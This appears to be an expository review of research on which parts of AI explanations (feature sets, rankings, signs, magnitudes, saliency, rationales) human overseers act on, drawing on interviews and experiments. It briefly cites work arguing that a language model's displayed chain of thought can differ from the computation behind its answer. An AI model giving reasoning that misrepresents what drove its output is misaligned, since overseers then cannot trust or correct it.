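# Which features of an explanation human overseers rely on when they decide

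## What an explanation shows and what it means to rely on part of it

In AI research, an explanation is information about what led an AI system to a particular output. For example, when a bank's model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, the screen may list the facts that raised or lowered the prediction. When a hospital's model reports pneumonia, a patch of colour may mark the area of the X-ray that most influenced the result. One purpose of these explanations is to help an overseer, the person who can accept, reject or change the system's output, or who approves the system for use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. A loan officer makes the first kind of decision for each application, while a bank's risk committee may make the second kind once, after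 looking through a few dozen cases with their explanations.

Overseers may use only part of an explanation. One loan officer may check only whether age is among the listed factors, while another adds up the numbers shown. Explanations can change slightly for reasons unrelated to the applicant, and whether such a change does any harm depends on which part people act on.

### Three forms of explanation

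A feature is a single item of input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel. A feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to one prediction. A saliency map shows these scores as highlighting over an image, a text or a signal such as a heart trace. For text, the highlighting is usually colour over the words (*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 2022). A rationale is an explanation in words. It may be a sentence or two of justification, or the step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, that a language model displays before its answer.

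An explanation's form limits what an overseer can see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes Grad-CAM, a common way of making saliency maps for image models. Grad-CAM takes the maps from a late layer of the network, weights each map by how strongly it affects the score for the diagnosis in question, adds them together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A radiologist therefore sees roughly where the evidence for pneumonia lay, but none of the evidence against it. A rationale such as "income covers the repayments, though existing debt is high" gives evidence in both directions but no numbers.

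### How LIME and SHAP arrive at scores

LIME, introduced in a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, is one of two methods that recur throughout the research on feature attributions. It needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and gets the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the features' scores. A setting called K caps the number of features in the formula, so the length of the list reflects the designer's choice rather than how many features the model used.

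SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, starts from the average prediction, the best guess when nothing about the applicant is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the shift that follows. The order matters: income may move the prediction a great deal if it comes first and much less once employment is known. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders, of which five features have 120. The scores then add up exactly:

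prediction = average prediction + sum of all the features' scores

LIME's scores, with its usual settings, need not add up this way. A LIME score is a slope in a fitted formula and a SHAP score is a share of the distance from the average, so 0.30 from one is not comparable with 0.30 from the other. Nearly all of the 25 data scientists interviewed by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, made the same point. Sarpong and Commey add that even within one method, a score holds only relative to a starting point. For a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, they show two valid ways to divide the credit. Each input gets half when both start at 0, but the second gets all of it when the first starts at 1.

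### The five parts of an explanation

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.75 probability of repaying, compared with an average of 0.50, and the loan officer sees these SHAP scores.

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 |
| Debt | −0.22 |
| Employment | +0.10 |
| Age | +0.09 |
| Postcode | −0.02 |

Set membership is whether a given feature is among those the explanation shows or puts at the top. The officer learns from the five names alone that the prediction used age and postcode. That may be enough to raise a question about discrimination, although postcode moved the prediction by only 0.02. Many displays show only the top-k set, which is the k features with the largest scores, regardless of their order. If k is three, the officer sees income, debt and employment, and cannot tell from the display that age played a role.

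The ranking orders the features by the size of their scores, here ignoring plus and minus signs. The officer can see from it that income outweighed debt, but not that debt leads employment by 0.12 while employment leads age by 0.01. Some readers care only about the order of one pair, such as whether salary outranks credit score, which Krishna and colleagues treat separately from the order of the top features.

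A feature's sign shows whether it pushes towards or against the prediction. Income, employment and age push towards repayment, while debt and postcode push against it. An officer can compare these signs with what bankers know, and a plus beside a large debt would look like a fault in the model. The signs alone don't give the overall balance, because three features for repayment and two against could add up to almost any total.

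Magnitude is the size of a score, which gives more information than its rank. Here, income counts three times as much as employment, employment and age count almost equally, and postcode hardly matters. If the officer also has the signs, they can add up the scores to get 0.49 for and 0.24 against, which puts the result 0.25 above the average. Not everyone does this, and *CoAX* (2026) models both readers who attend only to the top features and readers who add up the scores.

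Localization is where the highlighting falls in an image or signal. A table of loan features has no localization, but an explanation would have it if the model calculated income from a year of account balances and the screen highlighted part of the balance curve. The highlighting might fall on twelve salary payments or on one large transfer in March. Income could score +0.30 in both cases, but a careful officer would want to ask about the transfer.

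These parts can sometimes change separately. Shrinking every score by a fifth changes only the magnitudes, and changing debt from −0.22 to +0.22 flips its sign without changing its rank. But lowering employment from +0.10 to +0.08, a trivial change in magnitude, moves age into third place and the top-3 set.

None of the five parts shows what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. For example, a score of −0.22 for debt does not mean that clearing the debt would raise the probability by 0.22. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) calls such missing details unspecified information. In its online study of 200 people, readers tended to fill in these details themselves, most readily from the explanations they found easiest to understand. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found a related overconfidence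 among participants who saw the least accurate explanations in its experiment, 37% of whom still said that they understood how the AI worked.

### What counts as relying on a part

An overseer relies on a part of an explanation if changing that part, while everything else stays fixed, changes the decision. For a given applicant and a given prediction, the strength of reliance is a difference between two probabilities:

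reliance on a part = Pr(accept, with the part as it is) − Pr(accept, with the part altered)

A difference in either direction counts as reliance. Nobody can judge the same application a second time without being influenced by the first, so experimenters randomly assign people to see one of the two versions and compare the groups' decisions.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same causal logic to whole explanations. Their "behavioral value" is the difference in expected decision quality between people with and without the explanation. People rely on part of an explanation when it changes their decisions, whether or not those decisions improve. If seeing age on the list led officers to turn down ten good applicants and ten bad ones, twenty decisions would have changed even though average decision quality might stay the same. Guo and colleagues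 cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations brought no significant gain in decision quality, but people could still have relied on them heavily.

They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already sees the model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is a function of those inputs and that prediction. Explanations can help people only because people do not extract everything from the inputs and prediction. Therefore, nobody can tell which part of an explanation an overseer will act on just by inspecting it, and finding out takes an experiment with people.

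The ranking cannot change unless some score does, so it is hard to vary the ranking while keeping "everything else fixed". One way round this is to compare score changes of equal size. Moving employment from +0.10 to +0.08 alters the order and the top-3 set, while moving income from +0.30 to +0.28 alters neither. If only the employment change affects decisions, magnitude is an unlikely cause. Repeating the test with all five features always on the screen would then help separate the effect of ranking from that of set membership.

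People's reports that they use part of an explanation are weaker evidence that they rely on it, because people do not always know what guided them. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Looking at a part is also weaker evidence, because a doctor may study a highlighted spot for ten seconds before dismissing it, and may take in a minus sign at a glance.

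Trust in a system is an attitude, while reliance on it is a behaviour, a distinction that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) traces to research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because it was available at two in the morning. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of only .425 between trusting the system and following its advice. People usually trust a system as a whole, so a rise in trust cannot show which part of the explanation caused it.

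### Outcome measures and why they disagree

Agreement is the share of cases in which the overseer's final decision matches the AI's output. An override is a decision against that output. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. The same performance can score very differently on these measures. Suppose two officers each judge ten applications, and the model is right on eight.

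| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Overrides | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Correct final decisions | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Officers A and B are equally accurate, but A overrelies as much as an overseer can and B never does. A display that made officers like A decide like B would show a large improvement in a study of overreliance but none in a study of accuracy.

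Agreement is also a weak measure of reliance because it can be coincidental. An officer who would have approved the loan anyway agrees with the model without relying on it. In most recent experiments, participants therefore decide once before seeing the advice and again afterward. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices rather than people who make such decisions for a living.

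Overreliance has more than one definition. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) count only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree, and measure how often the person then goes with the AI. They call it overreliance when this rate is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. Suppose officer A is right 70% of the time alone and cannot tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones. The best policy is then to follow the model every time, so by their definition A does not over-rely at all, despite accepting both wrong outputs. They also split any shortfall in performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which is a better guide to what went wrong. But it is more common to define overreliance simply as accepting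 incorrect advice, as 13 of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review did, and the word has that meaning here.

In forward simulation, people predict the AI's output, often from its explanation. This tests how well they understand the model, not how well they judge the case. An officer who sees a net score of +0.25 can predict that the model will favour the applicant without having any opinion on whether the applicant will pay. People who do well at forward simulation can therefore still over-rely on the AI.

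Self-reported trust is a participant's own rating of their trust in a system. For example, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asks participants to rate on a seven-point scale whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, and measures agreement and error detection separately. Critics cited in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) call such scales unreliable and open to bias. That study instead measures "demonstrated trust", which is another name for reliance. Two papers that both report an effect on trust may therefore have measured different things.

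### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Some authors call it correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show how much the two can differ by imagining a system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlighting than without it because odd-looking highlights go with errors, even though the highlighting never reflects how the model decided. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Neither is reliance, since people may act consistently on a part that is false.

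Later work applies the distinction to rationales. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) argue that displayed reasoning often differs from the computation that produced the answer. They classify about 21.7% of 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers as relying on chain of thought for interpretability. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that existing tests generally judge a whole response, not the role of each step. An overseer who acts on one sentence of a rationale needs to know the role of that sentence, which these tests generally don't measure.

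Stability is how little an explanation changes when nothing relevant to the decision has changed. LIME can be unstable because it draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same applicant and the same model can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this source of uncertainty. Sarpong and Commey describe the same sampling error in approximate versions of SHAP, though an exact calculation avoids it for models built from decision trees.

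A stable explanation can still be worthless. If a bank printed the same five scores for every applicant, its explanations would be perfectly stable and fairly plausible, but not faithful. A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If a model reaches similar outputs in two similar cases by different reasoning, faithful explanations of those cases have to differ. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption in the field that excludes this possibility, namely that a model that treats two similar cases alike reasoned about them alike, so an explanation that differs between them must be unfaithful.

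Formal definitions of stability often limit how much the whole list of scores can change when the input changes slightly, but the change an overseer sees may depend on which part of the list they use. If a second run scores employment at +0.08 instead of +0.10, an officer who adds up the scores sees a shift of 0.02, while one who reads only the top three sees that age has replaced employment.

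## Interviews and surveys on which parts people say they use

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies for half an hour each. All 25 used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work, both to understand their models and to explain them to customers and managers. The researchers asked what would count as a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. The question was practical because 22 of the 25 almost always ran several methods on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

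| What the data scientists said | People (of 25) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The set of top features is the most critical information | 21 | 84% |
| The signs of the top features are critical | 19 | 76% |
| They consider the order of the top features carefully | 18 | 72% |
| They check the relative order of particular features of interest | 16 | 64% |
| Scores from different methods are not directly comparable | 24 | 96% |

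The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features, so they would still see the same ones if employment and age swapped third and fourth place.

One interviewee explained how the sign of a feature's contribution could determine whether they trusted a prediction. For the same loan denial, they would trust the prediction if the explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial, but not if it showed bankruptcy counting against it, because only the first fits what lenders know about bankruptcy.

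The interviews don't establish which of these parts matters most. Only two more people mentioned the top set than the signs, and even the widest gap, between the top set and the relative order of chosen features, is five people. Suppose five people mentioned the top set but not the relative order, and nobody did the reverse. If the two were equally important to people, a split that lopsided would still occur about one time in sixteen.

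The 96% figure is about comparisons between methods, so we can't conclude from it that people ignore magnitude within one explanation. A data scientist who refuses to compare SHAP scores with LIME scores can still notice that SHAP scored income three times as high as employment. Krishna and colleagues measured agreement by comparing sets of features, their signs and their order, and left out magnitude. That suits a comparison of LIME with SHAP, but it would miss a large change in magnitude between two runs of the same method if the order stayed the same.

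### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study to see what people do when explanations conflict. It also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and 12 of the 25 had taken part in the interviews. The study used a model that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features, including age, race and number of earlier crimes. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, which the researchers had picked because the two explanations in each pair disagreed strongly. Bars showed the sign and size of each feature's score, and the screen named the two methods. The researchers told participants to assume that the high-risk prediction was correct, so they only had to decide which explanation to rely on.

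When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, 66.7% of the time. They chose Gradient times Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's sensitivity to it, only 7% of the time. Many of their reasons had little to do with the bars. Of the reasons, 33% concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper came out, and another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. If the names had been hidden, participants could not have chosen this way and might have paid more attention to the scores.

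In another 32% of the reasons, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. These participants did use the explanations' contents, citing both the absolute and the relative values of particular features, which is some evidence that magnitude matters to them within one explanation. One participant objected to the signs, thinking it unlikely that every feature had pushed towards a positive prediction. Another noticed that Gradient times Input gave weight only to age and race, and suspected that the underlying data were biased.

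The researchers also asked participants how they handled such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven relied on rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, five had no clear way to decide, and two used measurements such as fidelity. The paper combines the first two groups, 12 people in all, when it reports that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or were uncertain.

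Later work suggests that the habit has persisted. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, allowing several answers to many questions. As reasons for choosing a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research. The most common way of checking an explanation, used by 44.1%, was to compare it with expert knowledge. This check tests plausibility more than faithfulness. If a model wrongly relies on postcode, a banker will find a faithful explanation odd but see nothing wrong with a false one that lists income and debt. The banker can learn from the odd explanation only by treating it as possible evidence against the model, not as a reason to switch explanation methods.

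### Lay people reading a ranking

People without technical training also compare explanations with what they already believe. In 2019, Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI (*EUCA*, 2021). Participants imagined using AI to price a house, estimate their risk of diabetes, judge a self-driving car or prepare for an exam on birds. They then sorted paper cards showing different kinds of explanation and picked the ones that would help. Feature attribution was a popular choice, selected 143 times out of a possible 248. It appeared as a bar chart for tabular data and as a colour map or boxes for images.

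When participants wanted to verify the AI's decision, they compared the ranking of the features with their own judgement. A few suggested showing only the ranking and hiding the scores until the user asked for them. Another suggestion was to let users hide every feature that scored below a cut-off they chose. Both changes would simplify the screen, but with a cut-off, a small difference in score could determine whether a feature is shown. With a cut-off of 0.10, the loan officer would see employment at +0.10 but not if a second run gave +0.08.

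Participants used the same bars differently when they wanted to improve an outcome. One saw that body weight ranked above exercise in the diabetes prediction and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. Some participants assumed that a feature's importance to the model showed what would happen if they changed that feature. Yet Jin and colleagues report that all 32 participants understood feature attribution intuitively. This fits the later finding by Xuan and colleagues that easily understood explanations can lead people to make such assumptions.

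The researchers chose the features on the cards by hand as placeholders, without running a model. Participants could say what they would look for, but the study could not test whether checking the ranking would have helped them catch a wrong prediction.

### Legal experts reading SHAP plots

Data scientists and lay people both found the order of features useful, but the legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) had trouble with the plots themselves. Nine experts on European data protection law completed a questionnaire about a bank that had refused a customer credit, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts answered the questionnaire as the bank's in-house legal consultant, and the explanations were intended for the customer.

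Eight of the nine experts saw SHAP plots for an individual applicant. Their verdicts ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and two experts thought the plots might mislead people. One said they usually understood written text better than plots. In the interviews, experts generally favoured combining text and plots. One wanted layers of detail that customers could open with a click, and some of the lay participants had similarly wanted scores on demand.

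State and colleagues could not identify any part of the information that the experts considered more relevant than the rest. The data scientists had emphasized the top features, but the experts had a different task, which was to judge whether a customer could understand the refusal and contest it. One expert said that customers who saw the SHAP explanation would at least "know where to further inquire", and another comment was that customers could contest the decision without understanding the explanation. The names of the features may be enough for that purpose, because a customer who sees debt on the list can check whether the bank has the right figure, regardless of its score.

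Some experts also wanted a justification, which a list of scores doesn't provide. A score of −0.22 for debt shows how the model treated debt, but not why the bank is entitled to count it so heavily. The experts gave nearly the same answers for a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one it had wrongly rated as high-risk. Their views are therefore a better guide to the format people want than to whether SHAP plots help anyone notice a mistake.

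A survey in *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) found a similar difficulty outside the legal field. Participants read a SHAP plot for a prediction about a battery's condition, and those who knew less about machine learning struggled with it. They found a chatbot's written version easier to understand. However, everyone saw the plot first, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing the same prediction a second time. A written version can also omit the plot's scores.

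### What people's own accounts can establish

Interviews are good at showing where readers get stuck and what unexpected uses they make of an explanation, such as planning a diet from a bar chart. They are much weaker evidence of what readers rely on. A data scientist who says they consider the order of features carefully may react only to the first one. Listening to people reason aloud as they decide is more likely to reveal this.

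What people want from an explanation can differ even more from what they act on. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language-processing systems. Their main requirements were faithfulness and simplicity, and 73% had low satisfaction with current methods. But people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, so they may sincerely want faithfulness and still choose whichever explanation looks right, as some of the data scientists did. Dhaini and colleagues warn that self-reports are subjective and that percentages from such a small sample do not generalize.

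Satisfaction with explanations is not a more reliable guide. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76.5% said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44.1% had struggled to know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. They also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused.

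### Data scientists and people who review single cases

Data scientists mostly use explanations to work on a model. In the same 2026 survey, their main goals were understanding patterns in data, increasing trust and debugging, and only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. Jin and colleagues contrast such technical users, whose needs are fairly uniform, with end users, whose goals vary even within one task. For example, a seller may use the explanation of a house price to find ways of raising it, while an estate agent wants to know why the AI's price differs from their own. Data scientists' answers are therefore more relevant to approving a system than to accepting one of its outputs. Someone approving a loan model may want to know whether postcode is often among the top features across hundreds of applicants, while a loan officer has to decide about one applicant.

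A data scientist can run several explanation methods on one prediction and notice that they conflict, but a loan officer usually gets one explanation from a method that someone else chose. The officer therefore has no way to see when another method would have ranked different features highest.

The data scientists' objection to comparing scores matters less to this officer, because every applicant's SHAP scores come from the same model. Debt might score −0.22 for one applicant and −0.05 for the next, and the officer can reasonably ask why. The size of a score may therefore matter more to people who review cases than the interviews with data scientists suggest.

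## Think-aloud studies and models of how people reason from scores

For *CoAX*, three researchers at the National University of Singapore listened to 20 undergraduates think aloud as they reasoned from feature scores. The researchers turned each way of reasoning they heard into a formula and compared the formulas with the answers of 335 people online.

Both studies used forward simulation. Participants saw five features of a case, such as a wine's alcohol content and pH, and guessed which of two labels the AI had given it. Each student did two sessions of ten cases. In sessions with explanations, they guessed first without the explanation and then with it, before seeing the AI's answer so they could learn from their mistakes.

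The explanations came in two versions. Signed attributions appeared as unnumbered bars, with colour showing which label a feature favoured and length showing how strongly. For importance scores, the researchers set every negative score to zero, so a feature that counted against the AI's prediction had no bar. On the loan officer's screen, income, employment and age would keep their bars, but debt and postcode would lose theirs. The officer would not see that debt had any effect, even though it counted against the applicant.

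### Four strategies

All the students who saw signed scores added them up, at least roughly. They compared the bars of one colour with those of the other and chose the stronger side. They often looked only at the longest bars, and considered the shorter ones when the two sides seemed close. One student chose a label "because Alcohol has a very large red bar", and another approximated the sum by counting.

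Some students also summed the unsigned scores, but they had to give each bar a direction themselves. They did this by recalling from earlier cases whether, say, high sulphates had gone with the first label or the second, and then weighed the two sides. If they remembered wrongly, they could count a correct score as evidence for the wrong label. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found the same habit of filling in missing details in interviews with nine people about explanations of credit decisions.

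Other students used the unsigned scores only to decide where to look. They picked the features with the longest bars, read those features' values and tried to remember an earlier case with similar values. For example, if alcohol and sulphates had the longest bars and both values were high, they chose the label the AI had given when both were high before. In the fitted models, people who reasoned this way used about two features on average. They relied on the top-k set, which the data scientists had called the most critical information.

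A few students looked for patterns in the scores alone. One student's rule was that the AI would choose the first label whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. This strategy is unreliable because it uses the features' ranking and ignores their values. For example, income could rank first for one applicant because it is very high and for another because it is very low.

In the remaining strategy, students ignored the explanation. One of them had tried to use the importance scores but gave up after they led to wrong guesses. These students picked a few features that seemed to separate the two labels across all the cases, and compared each new case with earlier ones on those features. Students who had no explanation did the same.

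### The summing formula applied to the loan

*CoAX* represents summing with a formula for the probability that a person guesses a given label. For the loan, it is:

Pr(guesses "repay") = σ(ζ × sum of the signed scores), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 0.5. The number ζ, which differs from person to person, sets how strongly someone responds to the total. If the scores have no signs, the formula multiplies each one by +1 or −1, depending on the direction the person remembers for that feature.

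The loan officer's five scores add up to +0.25. The average fitted ζ for people who summed was about 2.8, which gives a 67% chance of guessing "repay". The study used scores on other scales, so percentages like this are only illustrative, but they show which changes matter to someone who sums.

| Change to the explanation | Total | Chance of guessing "repay" |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.25 | 67% |
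| Employment falls from +0.10 to +0.08 | +0.23 | 66% |
| Debt changes from −0.22 to +0.22 | +0.69 | 87% |
| Income changes from +0.30 to −0.30 | −0.35 | 27% |

The small change to employment makes almost no difference, but a flipped sign on income reverses the likely guess.

If the officer saw only the unsigned scores, debt and postcode would contribute nothing to the total. An officer who remembered the other three directions correctly would reach a total of +0.49 and have an 80% chance of guessing "repay". If they misremembered the direction of income, the total would be −0.11 and the chance would be 42%.

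### How common each strategy was

Each of the 335 online participants worked with one of three datasets, each with five features. The AI predicted a wine's quality, the type of forest on a plot of land, or whether an adult had a high income. After ten practice cases in each of two sessions, participants predicted the AI's output without feedback for 18 cases with their explanation and 18 without it. The researchers then looked for the strategy that best matched each person's 18 answers. The ranges below cover the three datasets.

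| Strategy while the explanation was on screen | Signed scores | Unsigned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the scores | 100% | 37–39% |
| Ignoring the explanation | 0% | 22–35% |
| Matching past cases on the top features | 0% | 18–37% |
| Reading patterns in the scores alone | 0% | 3–7% |

A coin flip matched the answers of another 14.2% of participants better than any modelled strategy did. The researchers excluded these people when they compared strategies, and the shares in the table add up to about 100% without them. If they were spread evenly across the conditions, about a third of all participants shown unsigned scores summed them. The researchers suggest that the excluded participants may not have been conscientious, but someone using a strategy the researchers hadn't modelled could also look random.

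Participants with signed scores also predicted the AI's output best.

| Dataset | No explanation | Unsigned scores | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Forest type | 58% | 62% | 95% |
| Wine quality | 61% | 65% | 84% |

The advantage of signed over unsigned scores was statistically significant for forest type and wine quality, but not for income. It also depended on having the explanation on the screen. When the researchers removed the signed scores, only 32–65% of the participants who had trained with them still reasoned by summing, and the rest went back to relying on a few familiar features.

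### What the strategies imply about sign and magnitude

These results suggest that signs matter a great deal in forward simulation. People who saw them settled on one strategy, while people who didn't were split between four, including one that ignored the explanation. But the unsigned version also hid the size of every opposing score, so some of the benefit of signed scores may have come from seeing debt's score of 0.22 rather than its minus sign. A display with all five bars at full length and in one colour would separate the two effects, but *CoAX* did not test one.

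The evidence on magnitude is weaker, because several shortcuts give the same answer as summing in most cases. For the loan officer's applicant, the total, the longest bar and three of the five signs all favour repayment. Only unusual cases produce different answers for different strategies. If debt scored −0.42, the total would be +0.05, but someone who went by the longest bar would guess "default". If debt scored −0.52, the total would be −0.05, and only someone who counted signs would guess "repay".

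*CoAX* reports no fitted alternative to summing for people with signed scores except random guessing, so the figure of 100% doesn't show that summing explained their answers better than counting signs would have. *CoAX* matched individual answers more closely than three general-purpose machine-learning models. But on a measure that penalizes extra adjustable settings, where lower is better, it scored 25.7 with signed scores, while two of those models scored 22.3 and 21.3.

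Excluding the 165 people who failed comprehension questions may have made signs look easier to use than they are. One question asked people with signed scores to pick the two features that pushed towards a given label, so everyone who remained in that group could read a sign.

In *Rules or Weights?*, a second project by the same team, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 24 undergraduates as they used a single linear formula for every case. The formula gave each feature a weight, which the students had to multiply by the feature's value. Some did this roughly. Others noted only whether a weight was positive or negative and judged by eye whether the value was high or low. These students learned much of each feature's importance from feedback rather than from the size of its weight.

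The researchers then fitted a model of these strategies to the answers of 340 people online. The fitted model mostly used the sign-based strategy for wine and rough calculation for mushrooms, where the weights were smaller and the arithmetic easier. In its simulations, the sign-based strategy was right 73.3% of the time for wine, compared with 48.1% for calculation. For mushrooms, calculation was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the sign-based strategy. Whether people use magnitudes may therefore depend on how much work the display leaves them to do.

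The task mattered too. When students had to change one feature to reverse the AI's prediction, they tended to pick one with a large weight. A bank customer who wants to know what to change may therefore care more about the ranking than someone who only wants to guess the prediction.

### From predicting the AI to judging a case

A loan officer already sees the model's prediction and has to judge whether it is right, so they may use the scores differently from participants in forward simulation.

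*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks using photographs of meals. In one online experiment, 183 people did forward simulation, predicting whether an AI would judge a meal to be above a certain fat content. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The explanations were either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognized. People who predicted the AI's output were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. But when people judged the meals themselves and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. Neither explanation contained feature scores, so the study can't show whether summing carries over to real decisions, but it does show that this needs to be tested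 separately.

The study also raised a problem with thinking aloud. Most people who made the decisions silently preferred the ingredient lists. When 11 others thought aloud during the same task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants study them harder. Think-aloud studies may therefore overstate how carefully people normally read scores.

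### Weighing scores against intuition

In a later think-aloud study, people made the decisions themselves. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Participants judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a biography described. They first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the AI's prediction. Half of the cases came with LIME scores and half with two similar examples, each shown with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases.

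Participants overrode the AI for three kinds of reasons. Some had a strong opinion about the case, such as one who thought truck drivers earned more than the AI had predicted. Some objected to something in the explanation. Some doubted the AI itself, for example when gender had a high score and they suspected bias.

When participants discussed the scores, they most often commented on the weight of a single feature. One agreed that age was important but was "surprised by the magnitude", and two thought age should count for more than education. Bar charts led people to think about the size of a score, but when the same kind of score appeared as coloured highlighting over the words of the biographies, they tended to ask only whether a word was relevant.

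Paying attention to magnitude did not always help. A few participants reached the right answer on their own, saw that the AI agreed, and still switched to the wrong answer, mainly because they disagreed with a detail such as the exact weight of a feature. An overseer who acts on such details could also react to small score changes unrelated to the case.

Participants rarely compared the total evidence for and against a prediction. Chen and colleagues marked the quarter of explanations in which the scores on each side came closest to cancelling out. By their counts, participants saw such an explanation with 41 of 78 wrong predictions but only 23 of 130 correct ones. Near-balance was therefore a fairly good warning of an error, yet only a few participants mentioned it. In *CoAX*, people added up the scores when they had to guess the AI's answer. Most participants in Chen and colleagues' study,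 who were shown the answer, checked individual features instead.

The scores did not clearly improve accuracy. Participants judged 61.1% of incomes correctly alone and 60.6% with LIME scores. For biographies, they judged 60.0% correctly alone and 64.4% with the scores. With similar examples, they reached about 71% on both tasks. The study was small, and Chen and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory, but two later studies also found that explanations did not improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's prediction. After they saw an explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence increased. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts who used Shapley values, the kind of score SHAP calculates, became more confident but did not perform better across 3,735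 interactions with an AI.

### When people look at explanations at all

People can rely on a feature's sign or rank only if they look at the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many people barely do. They analysed the decisions of 283 online participants, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed or did not follow this instruction.

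That figure exaggerates how many people ignored the explanation. The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well, and someone who looked only at the top feature would have missed it. The case was also the easiest in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on.

The timings support this interpretation. Participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Overseers may therefore look least carefully when they and the AI have made the same mistake, which is when noticing a suspicious sign or feature could help most. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants with LIME scores corrected only 3 of 47 such mistakes.

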